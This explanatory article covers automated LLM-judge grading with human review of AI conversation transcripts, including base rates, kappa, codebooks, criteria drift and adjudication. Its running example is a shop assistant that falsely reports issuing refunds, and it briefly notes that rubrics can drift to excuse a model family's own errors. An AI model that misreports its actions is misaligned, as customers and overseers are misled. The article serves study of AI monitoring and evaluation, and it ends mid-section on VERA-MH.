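# Automated Grading with Human Review for Finding Failures in AI Conversations

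## How an automated grader and human reviewers work together

Automated grading with human review is a method for finding failures in conversations with AI systems when there are too many conversations for people to read. A program checks the transcript of every conversation and marks those that seem to contain a particular failure, such as dangerous medical advice or an order the customer never placed. People then read some of the marked transcripts, and ideally some of the unmarked ones, to find out how far to trust the marks.

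The grader is a program, usually a large language model like those that produce the conversations. It works from a rubric, which is a written definition of the failure with examples and rules for doubtful cases. Many papers call such a grader an LLM judge. A flag is the grader's verdict that a transcript contains the failure. The method is appealing mostly because it can cover far more conversations than people can read. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Someone reading one conversation a minute, eight hours every working day, would need about twelve years to read them all.

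### The path of one transcript

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service assistant whose developers worry that it sometimes reports actions it never carried out. In one conversation, a customer asks for a refund, changes the address on another order, then returns to the refund. The assistant replies that the money is on its way, although it never issued the refund.

Developers first need a pool of transcripts to grade, which they can sample from real use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) drew 20,000 conversations at random from users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. (Several of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI.) Developers can also simulate conversations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tested a food-ordering agent with a program that picked a scenario, a language and a length of five to nine user turns. *Predicting LLM Safety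 Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, combines the two approaches by keeping the opening of a real, de-identified conversation and having the new model write the next reply. OpenAI applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour. The choice of pool limits what later results can show. A failure rate from simulated conversations applies to the simulator's scenarios, and even the Ash sample covers only users who had agreed to share their data for research.

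The next step is a cheap screen, because running a strong model on every transcript is expensive and most transcripts have nothing to do with the failure. Sharma and colleagues, who were looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to drop irrelevant material such as purely technical requests. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built a two-tier version for more than 3 million conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for themes such as loneliness or dependence. Each of twenty narrower classifiers ran only if a related broad one had detected its theme, and otherwise its label defaulted to "false".

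A screen can also miss failures. The screen in *Who's in Charge?* kept almost 90% of the conversations rated moderate or severe on any of the study's measures. The rest never reached the main grader, so improving that grader could not recover them.

The refund transcript concerns money, so it passes the screen and reaches the grader, which returns pass or fail and usually a short reason. The grader can catch the failure only if the developers also give it the log of the assistant's actions, because the assistant's last message looks fine on its own. Repeated runs of the same grader can give different results, so Stamatis and colleagues ran theirs four times on each conversation. For the September 2025 half of their sample, one flag out of four made a conversation eligible for clinicians to read. For the December half, they required three out of four, because the looser rule had produced more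 false flags than the clinicians could keep up with.

Flagged transcripts then wait in a queue for human review, and some systems add other cases to it. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026) describes a system that also forwards uncertain cases, answers that diverge between languages, and anything staff have marked by hand. Reviewers can also skip flagged transcripts that another system has already caught. The grader flagged 576 of the 10,000 conversations in the September Ash batch for possible suicidal or self-harm content. A separate live safety classifier had already caught 300 of these, so clinicians read the other 276. They confirmed such content in 45. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 42 of those 45 and failed to in the other three.

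The reviewer needs at least as much context as the grader had. In *EchoChain* (2026), a test of how voice assistants cope with interruptions, reviewers receive the full transcript and audio of each flagged conversation. They first discard unrealistic or inconsistent conversations, because a flawed simulation isn't evidence that the assistant failed. They then write a rubric for each remaining conversation and mark each reply pass or fail without knowing which model produced it. The shop's reviewer has an easier job and can confirm the flag after checking the action log and finding no refund.

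When two reviewers disagree, someone adjudicates by checking the conversation against the rubric again and deciding the label. In the Ash study, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, and a third decided the other 11.

Finally, the label may go into a published rate, such as Sharma and colleagues' finding that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. It may also lead to a repair. The system for trilingual agents closes a failure case only when the failure has not recurred for several consecutive test batches and the repair has caused no new failure of the same origin. The label may also inform a release decision. OpenAI's simulated deployments have already informed mitigations and deployment decisions, according to a post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

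### Offline evaluation and live moderation

Automated grading and human review take place after a conversation has ended. Live moderation acts during the conversation by blocking a reply, showing a warning or alerting a person. The two can use similar classifiers, and Ash has both. Its live system runs a fast model, tuned to miss little, over the user's messages, and a slower language model checks the messages it flags. If the check confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The separate audit of 20,000 stored conversations looked for problems that both the live system and the chatbot had failed to handle.

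Mistakes have different consequences in live moderation and offline grading. In live moderation, a false alarm interrupts a user unnecessarily, and a miss may leave someone in danger with no second chance to help. Offline, a false flag takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a miss leaves a defect in the product and an error in the reported rate. A threshold that suits one setting can therefore be wrong for the other. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the education company MagicSchool keeps its offline graders separate from the moderation that alerts teachers in real time.

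### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose the shop has 100,000 transcripts, and in 500 of them the AI falsely says it completed an action. In practice nobody would know that number, which is the reason for building the pipeline, but the example needs one for the arithmetic. Suppose also that the grader flags 90% of the transcripts with this failure and passes 98% of those without it.

| | Failure present | No failure | Total |
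|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 1,990 | 2,440 |
| Passed | 50 | 97,510 | 97,560 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Four ratios describe this table.

- Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that really contain the failure: 500 out of 100,000, or 0.5%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real failures that the grader flags: 450 out of 500, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of failure-free transcripts that the grader passes: 97,510 out of 99,500, or 98%. One minus specificity is the false positive rate, here 2%.
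- Precision is the share of flags that are real failures: 450 out of 2,440, or 18.4%.

Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same numerator, the 450 failures the grader catches. Fewer than one in five flagged transcripts are real failures, though a manager who hears that the grader "catches 90% of failures" may expect nine in ten to be. The grader wrongly flags only 2% of the 99,500 good transcripts, but that is 1,990 transcripts, over four times the number of failures it catches.

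The same imbalance spoils the most tempting shortcut, which is to report the share of flagged transcripts as the failure rate. That share depends on both kinds of verdict:

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

For the shop, this gives a raw flag rate of 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0244, or 2.44%. That is almost five times the true rate of 0.5%, and most of the flags are the grader's mistakes. These mistakes also distort comparisons between months. If the shop's engineers fixed the problem completely, the flag rate would drop only from 2.44% to 2.00%, which would look like a modest improvement, because the grader would still wrongly flag 2% of transcripts.

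Real data show the same pattern. Besides reading flags, the clinicians in the Ash study labelled 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing any automated verdict. They found suicidal or self-harm content in six. The grader had flagged those six and five others. Its sensitivity on this sample was 100%, its specificity 99.2% (589 of 594) and its precision 54.5%, and its flag rate of 1.8% was nearly double the true rate of 1.0%. With only six cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54.1% to 100%, so the data are compatible with a grader that misses almost half. Because the grader was looking for risky content, a person still had to check whether the chatbot had responded properly. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six conversations.

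### Where the method came from

An early large-scale version of the pipeline came from DeepMind. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot, then ran a classifier over the chatbot's replies to find offensive ones. The classifier labelled 18,444 of the replies to the first half-million questions as offensive, or 3.7%.

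That 3.7% is a raw flag rate. The classifier agreed with human labels on 84.5% of its test data, but that data came from conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots, so we can't infer from it how many of the 18,444 flags were correct. Perez and colleagues wrote that a flawed classifier should only surface candidates for other classifiers or human annotators to validate, and they thought missed failures were a worse problem than false flags. They also found the kind of error that human checking is meant to catch. When they ran the classifier on the generated questions, it flagged 3.5 times as many questions as it had replies. In its training data a provoking human always spoke first, and the classifier had learned to associate offence with the opening speaker. Adding "Hello" before each question removed the excess.

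The phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a question and two chatbots' answers, asked which answer was better, and compared its choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, GPT-4's agreement with humans fell to 66%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

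The finding that automated judges agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, did much to make automated grading respectable. But it is weak evidence that they can find rare failures, because it is based on choosing the better of two answers. A judge can make the same choice as people whether both answers contain the failure or neither does. A grader looking for failures has to hold each transcript to a fixed standard. For example, a shop's assistant could be friendlier and clearer than a competitor's for nine turns and deserve to win the comparison, even though it makes a false claim about a refund in the tenth.

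Percentages of agreement also mean different things in the two tasks. With ties excluded, a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so 85% shows skill. In the shop's data, a grader that never flags anything would agree with a perfect human reader on 99.5% of transcripts but find no failures. Chance-corrected agreement addresses this by discounting the matches that label frequencies alone would produce. Agreement also depends on how difficult the cases are. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two chatbots widened. Zheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on scoring single answers, which is closer to failure detection, and it matched human preferences about equally well. However, they were still comparing it with human preferences, and they say the study largely neglects safety.

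### What people do in the pipeline

People have three jobs in all this: they supply reference labels, they confirm individual flags, and they check what the grader did not flag.

Developers score the grader against reference labels, which are derived from human judgments. The practitioners' guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends getting these labels from one expert in the product's field, who marks each conversation pass or fail and writes a critique explaining why. It suggests starting with about 30 examples and continuing until no new kinds of failure turn up. The developer then adds the critiques to the grader's instructions as worked examples and revises those instructions until the grader and the expert agree well enough. The measured level of agreement depends heavily on how strictly agreement is defined. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their grader's ratings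 fell within one level of the human rating, but their scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a grader's rating of "mild" counts as a success even if the human chose "moderate".

Confirming flags is the most visible of the reviewers' jobs and often the most tedious. At three minutes a transcript, checking the shop's 2,440 flags would take 122 hours. Reviewers would reject 1,990 of them, leaving 450 confirmed failures for engineers to act on. They would not find the 50 failures that the grader missed, because they open only flagged transcripts. Some projects skip this job altogether. Phang and colleagues let no human read the ChatGPT conversations, to protect users' privacy. They therefore treat their classifiers' output as descriptive statistics about patterns of use and don't claim that it is precise about individual conversations.

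Finding missed failures by reading unflagged transcripts is slow. The shop's 50 missed failures lie among 97,560 passes, so a reviewer picking at random would read about 1,950 transcripts for each failure found. But skipping this check can be worse. In one batch of 100 simulated conversations with the food-ordering agent, the automated quality gate flagged none, so a team reading only flagged transcripts would have reported no defects. Zhang and colleagues had people read all 100, and the readers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

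The cause was the gate, which did not use the grader's scores. It failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, returned no reply or broke a hard-coded check. In a related set of 220 conversations, the grader had attached notes about suspected bugs to 125, but none of these notes could have become a flag. Most described trouble with the order confirmation or the cart.

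## What counts as a failure and who decides

The shop's total of 500 failures depends on what counts as a failure. For example, the assistant might say a refund "should be on its way" when it hasn't issued one, or falsely claim to have issued a refund and then issue it two turns later. Reviewers can't label these conversations consistently until someone decides whether each is a failure.

### The parts of a failure label

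A failure label has four parts. If developers leave any of them open, two careful people can label the same transcript differently.

- The behaviour is what the assistant must do for the label to apply. In the shop, it says that it has completed an action when it has not.
- The unit is whatever receives the label, which can be one turn, a whole conversation, or a user with all their conversations.
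- The severity threshold is how serious the behaviour must be before it counts. The shop could count every false claim or only those that cost a customer money.
- The evidence required is what a reviewer must find before applying the label, such as a refund missing from the action log.

The choice of unit alone can change a failure rate many times over. Suppose the shop's 100,000 conversations contain 800,000 assistant replies and come from 25,000 customers. If each of the 500 bad conversations contains one false claim and each affects a different customer, the failure rate is about 0.06% of replies, 0.5% of conversations or 2% of customers. All three figures are correct, so a company can make its results look better by reporting only the lowest.

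The evidence required matters most when a transcript looks fine on its own, as the false refund does without the action log. Some developers also make the grader cite its evidence. RULERS, a system described in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), requires this for every scoring decision, which gives a reviewer something specific to check.

The shop could decide that a conversation is a failure if the assistant says at least once that it completed an action, the log shows that it had not, and the assistant does not fix this before the conversation ends, regardless of how much money is involved. Under this definition, the refund issued two turns late passes. It is still unclear whether "should be on its way" counts as saying the action was completed, and the shop's reviewers will argue about it.

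### How the definition sets the rate

Two teams studied Claude using Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models label conversations and researchers see only grouped results. The rates they reported differ by a factor of about 650. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported "friction" in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations from the consumer version of Claude, sampled from two weeks in April and May 2026. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. Most of the gap comes from what each team counted, though Claude and its users also changed somewhat in the months between the two samples.

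Shao and colleagues define friction as anything that impedes or slows a user's progress towards a goal. They screen each conversation for "a moment of friction, breakdown, difficulty, or misalignment", such as a wrong output, a misunderstanding or a round of clarification. A single moment counts, however minor, even if the AI is not at fault. They attributed 19.4% of the friction to the user alone (mostly because of vague requests), 38.6% to the model and 42.0% to both. A few cases came from users with adversarial aims, and some users responded to friction by pressing the AI to drop a refusal. An assistant that rightly refuses a harmful request can therefore add to the friction rate.

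Much of the friction was also useful. When users responded by directly repairing a misunderstanding, 61.8% of the conversations had a productive outcome, such as a clearer request or a better answer. A chatbot can therefore work well even if half of its conversations contain friction.

Narrower definitions give much lower rates from the same labels. If we count only friction that came from the model alone, the rate falls to 19.2% of all conversations (38.6% of 49.7%). If we count only friction from hallucination, where the model makes something up, it falls to 4.1%.

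Sharma and colleagues use a far stricter label. On their scale, an AI that leaves a small factual error uncorrected shows only "mild" potential for distorting reality. "Severe" requires something like confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. Lowering the threshold makes a large difference here too. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached at least "moderate" on one or more of the study's three kinds of distortion.

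Sharma and colleagues also varied the evidence required. A conversation counted as "potential" distortion if it could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. It counted as "actualized" only if the transcript showed signs that this had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The grader found actualized distortion of reality in 0.048% of conversations and actualized distortion of value judgements in none. The team regards these figures as lower bounds, because people who come to regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. Requiring evidence of harm makes each flag more convincing but misses harm that leaves no trace in the transcript.

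The 49.7% is also uncertain because it is a raw flag rate from a grader with unknown sensitivity and specificity. To check each measure, Shao and colleagues labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was right 56% of the time at first, and the team rewrote the instructions until it was right on all the sampled conversations. Since they tuned the instructions on those same conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of how often the model errs on new ones. The ten also came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, rather than from Claude's own traffic. Still, even if half of the friction flags were wrong, friction would be over 300 times as common as severe reality distortion potential.

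### How people make a reference label

Once developers have defined the failure, people apply the definition to a sample of transcripts using a codebook, the version of the rubric written for human labellers. The codebook lists the possible labels, what each includes and excludes, and how to treat borderline cases. According to research cited in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, representative examples increase agreement between human and automated graders, but too much complexity reduces it.

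At least two people should then label each transcript without seeing each other's answers, and preferably without seeing the grader's verdict, which can sway them. The developers measure how often the labellers disagree before anyone tries to resolve the disagreements. If the labellers talk first, their agreement shows only that they settled their differences, and the developers lose the best evidence of how clear the codebook is.

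The last step is adjudication, which *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), an evaluation of AI on questions about blood-cancer patients, describes in unusual detail. Two annotators answered each question independently and could abstain. If both abstained, the study dropped the question. If they otherwise did not directly agree, a senior haematologist examined the same record and decided the answer. When the two annotators had given different answers, the study also classified the disagreement, separating slips that would not alter a clinical decision from conflicts that would lead to different treatment. An overall agreement rate counts both kinds the same way, though only the second could hurt a patient.

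*SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, settled disagreements between annotators by consensus, majority vote and expert ruling. In the first two stages of labelling, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements to reach consensus, and a senior researcher in the science of learning decided any they could not resolve. In the third stage, three workers labelled each item and the majority label was used. All three chose different labels on 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%), and the senior researcher decided those too.

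Discussion, majority vote and an expert's decision can all settle a disagreement between reviewers, but they can produce the same label for very different reasons. Discussion works well when one person has overlooked a line in the transcript, because the other can point to it, but someone may also win the argument by being more confident or senior. Majority vote is quick, but if the developers keep only the winning label, a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. An expert can apply specialist knowledge consistently, but the expert's mistakes or personal preferences can affect every hard case. A team should therefore keep the original labels next to the final one and note how it settled the difference.

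Some researchers drop the transcripts that labellers disagree on. The remaining transcripts are easier to grade than those the grader will be used on, so its measured accuracy will probably be too high.

### How reading changes the criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found that it is hard for developers to finish the codebook before labelling starts. The researchers built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automated checks, and watched nine industry practitioners use it to grade a model that extracted entity names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but the grading led them to revise those criteria. The researchers called this criteria drift.

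Practitioners added criteria when they met a kind of bad output they had not thought of, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. One practitioner said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to giving bad grades just to be consistent with earlier ones, without believing the outputs were bad.

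Adding a criterion usually improves the codebook, because the reviewer has found a failure that it missed. Reinterpreting an existing criterion is riskier. If a reviewer relaxes "all" to "most", some failures become passes although the model is no better. Similarly, if the shop's reviewers read hundreds of casual promises about refunds, they may stop noticing them, and the failure rate will fall even if the model makes just as many.

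Short sessions with nine people can't show whether criteria eventually stop changing. The practitioners' guide described earlier assumes they do, since it advises developers to keep labelling until no new kinds of failure appear. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because their participants were adapting their criteria to one model's outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep forcing judges to refine the rules. The guide's advice seems workable for one version of a product, as long as developers expect to reopen the codebook when the product changes.

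Later researchers have built on the idea. *RubricCraft* (2026), which derives criteria from the points where different solutions diverge, names EvalGen as its closest precedent. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) studies how a model revises a rubric without human labels. Its results imply that a rubric can come to reflect the standards of the model family it is meant to grade, even when nobody is trying to raise the scores. If the shop's assistant and grader came from the same family and the grader could edit its own rubric, the rubric might stop penalizing the mistakes that family tends to make. The paper proposes checking each edit before accepting it, which still lets the rubric improve.

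Reviewers' standards can also drift while the written criteria stay the same. Showing reviewers some items twice without telling them is a simple way to check. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase that some readers of research papers find irritating, did this with two annotators. One gave the same label both times to 61 of 80 repeated items, and the other to 67. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers also rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. Irritation is more subjective than a missing refund, so the shop's reviewers should be more consistent, but a change of that size between batches could easily look like a change in the product.

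A practical way for reviewers to handle both kinds of drift is to record which version of the codebook each label followed and, when the codebook changes, relabel the earlier transcripts that the change affects.

### Planted failures

Researchers can try to avoid the uncertainty of human labels by planting the failures themselves, so that they know where each one is. But two studies that did this still had problems with their labels, for different reasons.

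Khoury, Lin and Mishra (2026), in *SAGE*, planted failures in dialogues where an assistant books hotels, trains and the like. Such an assistant keeps a record of what the user wants, with a field for each detail, and SAGE is a grader that checks how the record changes from turn to turn. The researchers planted four kinds of failure:

- The assistant ignored a value the user had given, so that it never reached the record.
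- It asked for the wrong piece of information next.
- It confirmed a booking before it had the required details.
- It wrote a value into the record that nothing in the conversation supported.

Two people then judged 200 turns, some with planted failures and some without. They could see the conversation, the reply, and the record before and after it, but not the planted labels or any grader's verdict. They agreed on 194 turns (97%). The planted labels matched their judgement on 158 of those 194, or 81.4%.

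Agreement varied widely by type of failure. The people judged all 14 premature confirmations to be failures, along with 95% of the 39 unsupported values and 73% of the 15 wrong questions. But of the 30 turns in which the assistant ignored a value, they called only one a failure. Without those 30, they would have agreed with the planted labels on 157 of 164 turns, or 96%.

The people who rejected the 29 labels may never have compared the user's message with the record field by field, and so missed real errors. Or they may have noticed the missing value but thought it unimportant because the assistant could still ask for it again later, which would mean they set a higher severity threshold than the researchers. Khoury and colleagues say that their procedure cannot tell these explanations apart. Asking "Did the assistant record what the user said?" and then, separately, "If not, is that a failure?"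 would have done so. The first question has a definite answer, but the second depends partly on whether the unit being judged is a turn or the whole conversation, because an omission that is harmless in one turn can lead to a wrong booking by the end.

The choice of label also changed which grader looked better. The researchers scored graders by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the planted labels on one dataset, SAGE's recommended version scored 0.864 and the best judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.789. Against the human labels on the audited turns, SAGE scored 0.825 and the best language-model judge scored 0.904. The two comparisons use different turns, but the ignored values account for almost all of SAGE's deficit in the second. Without them, SAGE scored 0.909 and the judge scored 0.920, a gap too small to show which is better.

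In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had trouble with a label that was too narrow. They studied models that answer questions from supplied passages. In one example, they changed the reported rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games in the United States from 48% to 35%. Three models wrote answers from the altered passages, then judged the answers against the originals without knowing what had changed.

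Another automated grader assigned the reference label, which recorded whether an answer had adopted the planted falsehood. The judges were told to flag any factual error, so when a judge correctly flagged a different error, the scoring counted it as a false positive. In one such case, the answer avoided a planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited that agency with an accounting rule that the sources attribute to a different body.

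A human adjudicator reviewed 25 of these apparent false positives and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22 the judge had found a real error of another kind, in two the reference label was mistaken, and one was unclear. Measured precision, which ranged from 77.9% to 94.0% depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answers, was therefore probably too low. The review does not rule out false alarms. Even in a random sample, finding none in 25 would be compatible with false alarms making up as much as about 12% of apparent false positives, and this sample was chosen to cover particular kinds of answer. The review also relied on a single adjudicator, who applied a strict standard of faithfulness to the sources. Selvam and Ghosh acknowledge that a narrower reading of the task would reclassify some of the 22 as products of the set-up.

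The adjudicator also checked nine of the apparent misses. Six were real, and in the other three the answer had not adopted the false claim. Among 23 flags scored as correct, one judge had reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, so the grader's explanation is worth reading even when its verdict matches the label.

The shop could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose its developers plant false refund claims in test conversations, and the grader flags a conversation where the refund claim was true but the assistant falsely said it had changed an address. If the reference label covers only refunds, this correct flag counts as a false positive. Before blaming the grader, developers should check that its instructions and the reference label cover the same failures.

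### Which disagreements adjudication can settle

When two people label a transcript differently, one of them may have been careless, the rubric may be vague, or they may hold different values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction for safety labels. It recommends better training and quality control when annotators make mistakes, clearer wording when the policy is ambiguous, and deliberation when people disagree about what is harmful. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) recounts earlier work that separated random variation between labellers from systematic differences, and traced disagreement to unclear labels, ambiguous texts and differences between the labellers.

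Disagreements caused by carelessness are the easiest to settle. If a reviewer skips the action log, or judges the user's message instead of the assistant's reply, a second reading against the rubric shows the mistake. But carelessness may explain only a small part of the disagreement. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 300 labels that people had given to the logical links between sentences, and attributed 11% to annotation error. Labeling those links is harder and more ambiguous than labeling most failures, so the share could be higher for the shop. Adjudication also can't correct an error that both reviewers make, because only disagreements go to the adjudicator. If the people in the SAGE study did overlook the ignored values, they made this kind of shared error.

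When a rubric is vague, an adjudicator's ruling has to become a rule in the rubric, and reviewers have to apply it to earlier transcripts as well. If the adjudicator only rules that "your refund should be on its way" is a false claim, the next reviewer to meet "I'm getting that sorted for you" will be just as unsure. Oesterling and colleagues found a case like this in human labels of chatbot safety. Some annotators marked replies as unsafe when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. These replies were officially labeled safe, but the policy was unclear about how to treat them, so the annotators had filled the gap with a reasonable interpretation.

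Failures are harder to judge when they depend on contested values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists shared a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes, yet their agreement was poor on all eight aspects they rated. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

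The lowest value was for how well the AI made its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another required only that the response suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Each applied a standard consistently, so the average of their scores matches neither standard.

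Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement is irreducible. That seems right about the psychiatrists' values but too strong about their labels. If the rubric had required an explicit reminder for a high score, the psychiatrists could probably have applied that rule and agreed much more often, though they would still have disagreed about whether it describes good care. In the Ash study, also in mental health, the two psychologists had a narrower question and rarely disagreed. They were checking for particular content, so they didn't need to agree on a theory of good therapy.

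Majority vote is a poor way to settle a question of values because it can hide a minority's view. Oesterling and colleagues fitted simple models to the labels of different demographic groups and found that most groups had identifiable reasons for calling some responses unsafe when the majority considered them safe. In one case, a user said the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly and then changed the subject. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators more often accepted it. The researchers do not claim that age caused the difference. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) also finds that culture affects safety labels, even in datasets not designed to provoke cultural disagreement.

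Developers can often work out why reviewers disagree. If reviewers label the same conversation differently when it is shown to them again without notice, they are probably careless or tired. If each reviewer is consistent but they differ from one another, the developers can add a rule to the rubric and have them label again. If the disagreement then disappears and nobody objects to the rule, the rubric was probably vague. Reviewers who follow the rule but think it is wrong disagree about values. Developers can't always separate vague wording from a disagreement about values, because clarifying a phrase such as "harmful advice" means deciding whose idea of harm to use.

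An adjudicator can still choose a label in a contested case, but that choice is a policy, and the people responsible for the product should make it openly. Suppose that besides the 500 failures, 200 of the shop's conversations contain a false claim that the assistant corrected before the conversation ended. One manager thinks these should count as failures because the customer was misled for a while, and another thinks no harm was done. The failure rate is 0.7% by the first view and 0.5% by the second. Rereading the conversations won't show which view is correct, so the shop should publish both figures with their definitions.

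## What agreement between grader and humans shows

Once people have settled the reference labels, developers run the grader on the same transcripts and measure how often its labels match theirs. Published studies usually report this agreement as one number, and a high number is the usual reason for trusting a grader. But the number also depends on how common failures are in the sample, so the shop's grader, unchanged, can score 0.30 on one sample and 0.88 on another on the same scale.

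### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of transcripts that two raters label the same way. It is stricter than the measure used by Sharma and colleagues, which counts ratings within one severity level of each other as agreement. Percent agreement is easy to understand but misleadingly high when failures are rare.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own flag rate but chose at random which transcripts to flag:

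kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a pass/fail label, the agreement expected by chance is the product of the grader's and the human reviewer's flag rates plus the product of their pass rates.

In the shop, the grader flags 2.44% of transcripts, and a perfect human reader would flag 0.5%. The agreement expected by chance is 0.0244 × 0.005 + 0.9756 × 0.995, or about 97.08%. They agree on the 450 failures the grader catches and the 97,510 good transcripts it passes, which together are 97.96% of all transcripts. Kappa is therefore (0.9796 − 0.9708) / (1 − 0.9708), or about 0.30.

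Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all raters' pooled labels differ. For two raters and a pass/fail label, alpha is usually very close to kappa, and for the shop it is also about 0.30. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters, even if some skipped transcripts, and researchers can make it penalize confusing "mild" with "severe" more than confusing "mild" with "moderate".

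### How the share of failures changes kappa

Suppose the shop's developers build a test set of 1,000 transcripts, half with the failure and half without. The grader still flags 90% of the failures and passes 98% of the rest, so it agrees with the reference labels on 940 transcripts. Now that half of the transcripts are failures, chance would produce only 50% agreement, and kappa rises to 0.88.

| Grader and sample | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
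|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's grader, all 100,000 transcripts | 97.96% | 97.08% | 0.30 |
| A grader that never flags, all 100,000 transcripts | 99.50% | 99.50% | 0 |
| Shop's grader, half failures and half not | 94.00% | 50.00% | 0.88 |

The useless grader in the middle row has the highest percent agreement of the three, but its kappa is zero, as it should be. The shop's grader has an excellent kappa in the balanced set and a poor one in the shop's full traffic. Each value is correct for its own sample, since 450 of the grader's 460 flags are real failures in the balanced set, compared with 450 of 2,440 in the full traffic.

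Researchers have a good reason to build balanced samples, since a random 1,000 of the shop's transcripts would contain about five failures, too few to test whether the grader can find them. But the kappa from a balanced sample doesn't describe the grader's performance in use, and a reader who sees 0.88 will wrongly expect flags that are nearly always right. Sensitivity and specificity carry over better, as long as the failures and good transcripts in the test set are about as difficult as those in real traffic. A study that validates on a balanced sample should report both rates and calculate what they imply at the prevalence where the grader will run.

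Even at the right prevalence, kappa doesn't distinguish a grader that raises too many false alarms from one that misses failures. A grader that caught only 90 of the shop's 500 failures and never flagged a good transcript would also have a kappa of 0.30. Reviewers would spend many hours reading false alarms from the shop's actual grader, while this one would miss 410 failures.

### VERA-MH: a grader compared with clinicians

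*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli et al., 2026) compared a grader with clinicians in unusual detail. The study tested VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation in which one language model plays a user, a chatbot replies, and another language model grades how the chatbot handled suicide risk.

The team simulated 90 conversations from ten user profiles whose risk levels ranged from none to immediate. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 each played the chatbot in 30. The rubric covers whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI. For each of these five, a rater chooses "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant".

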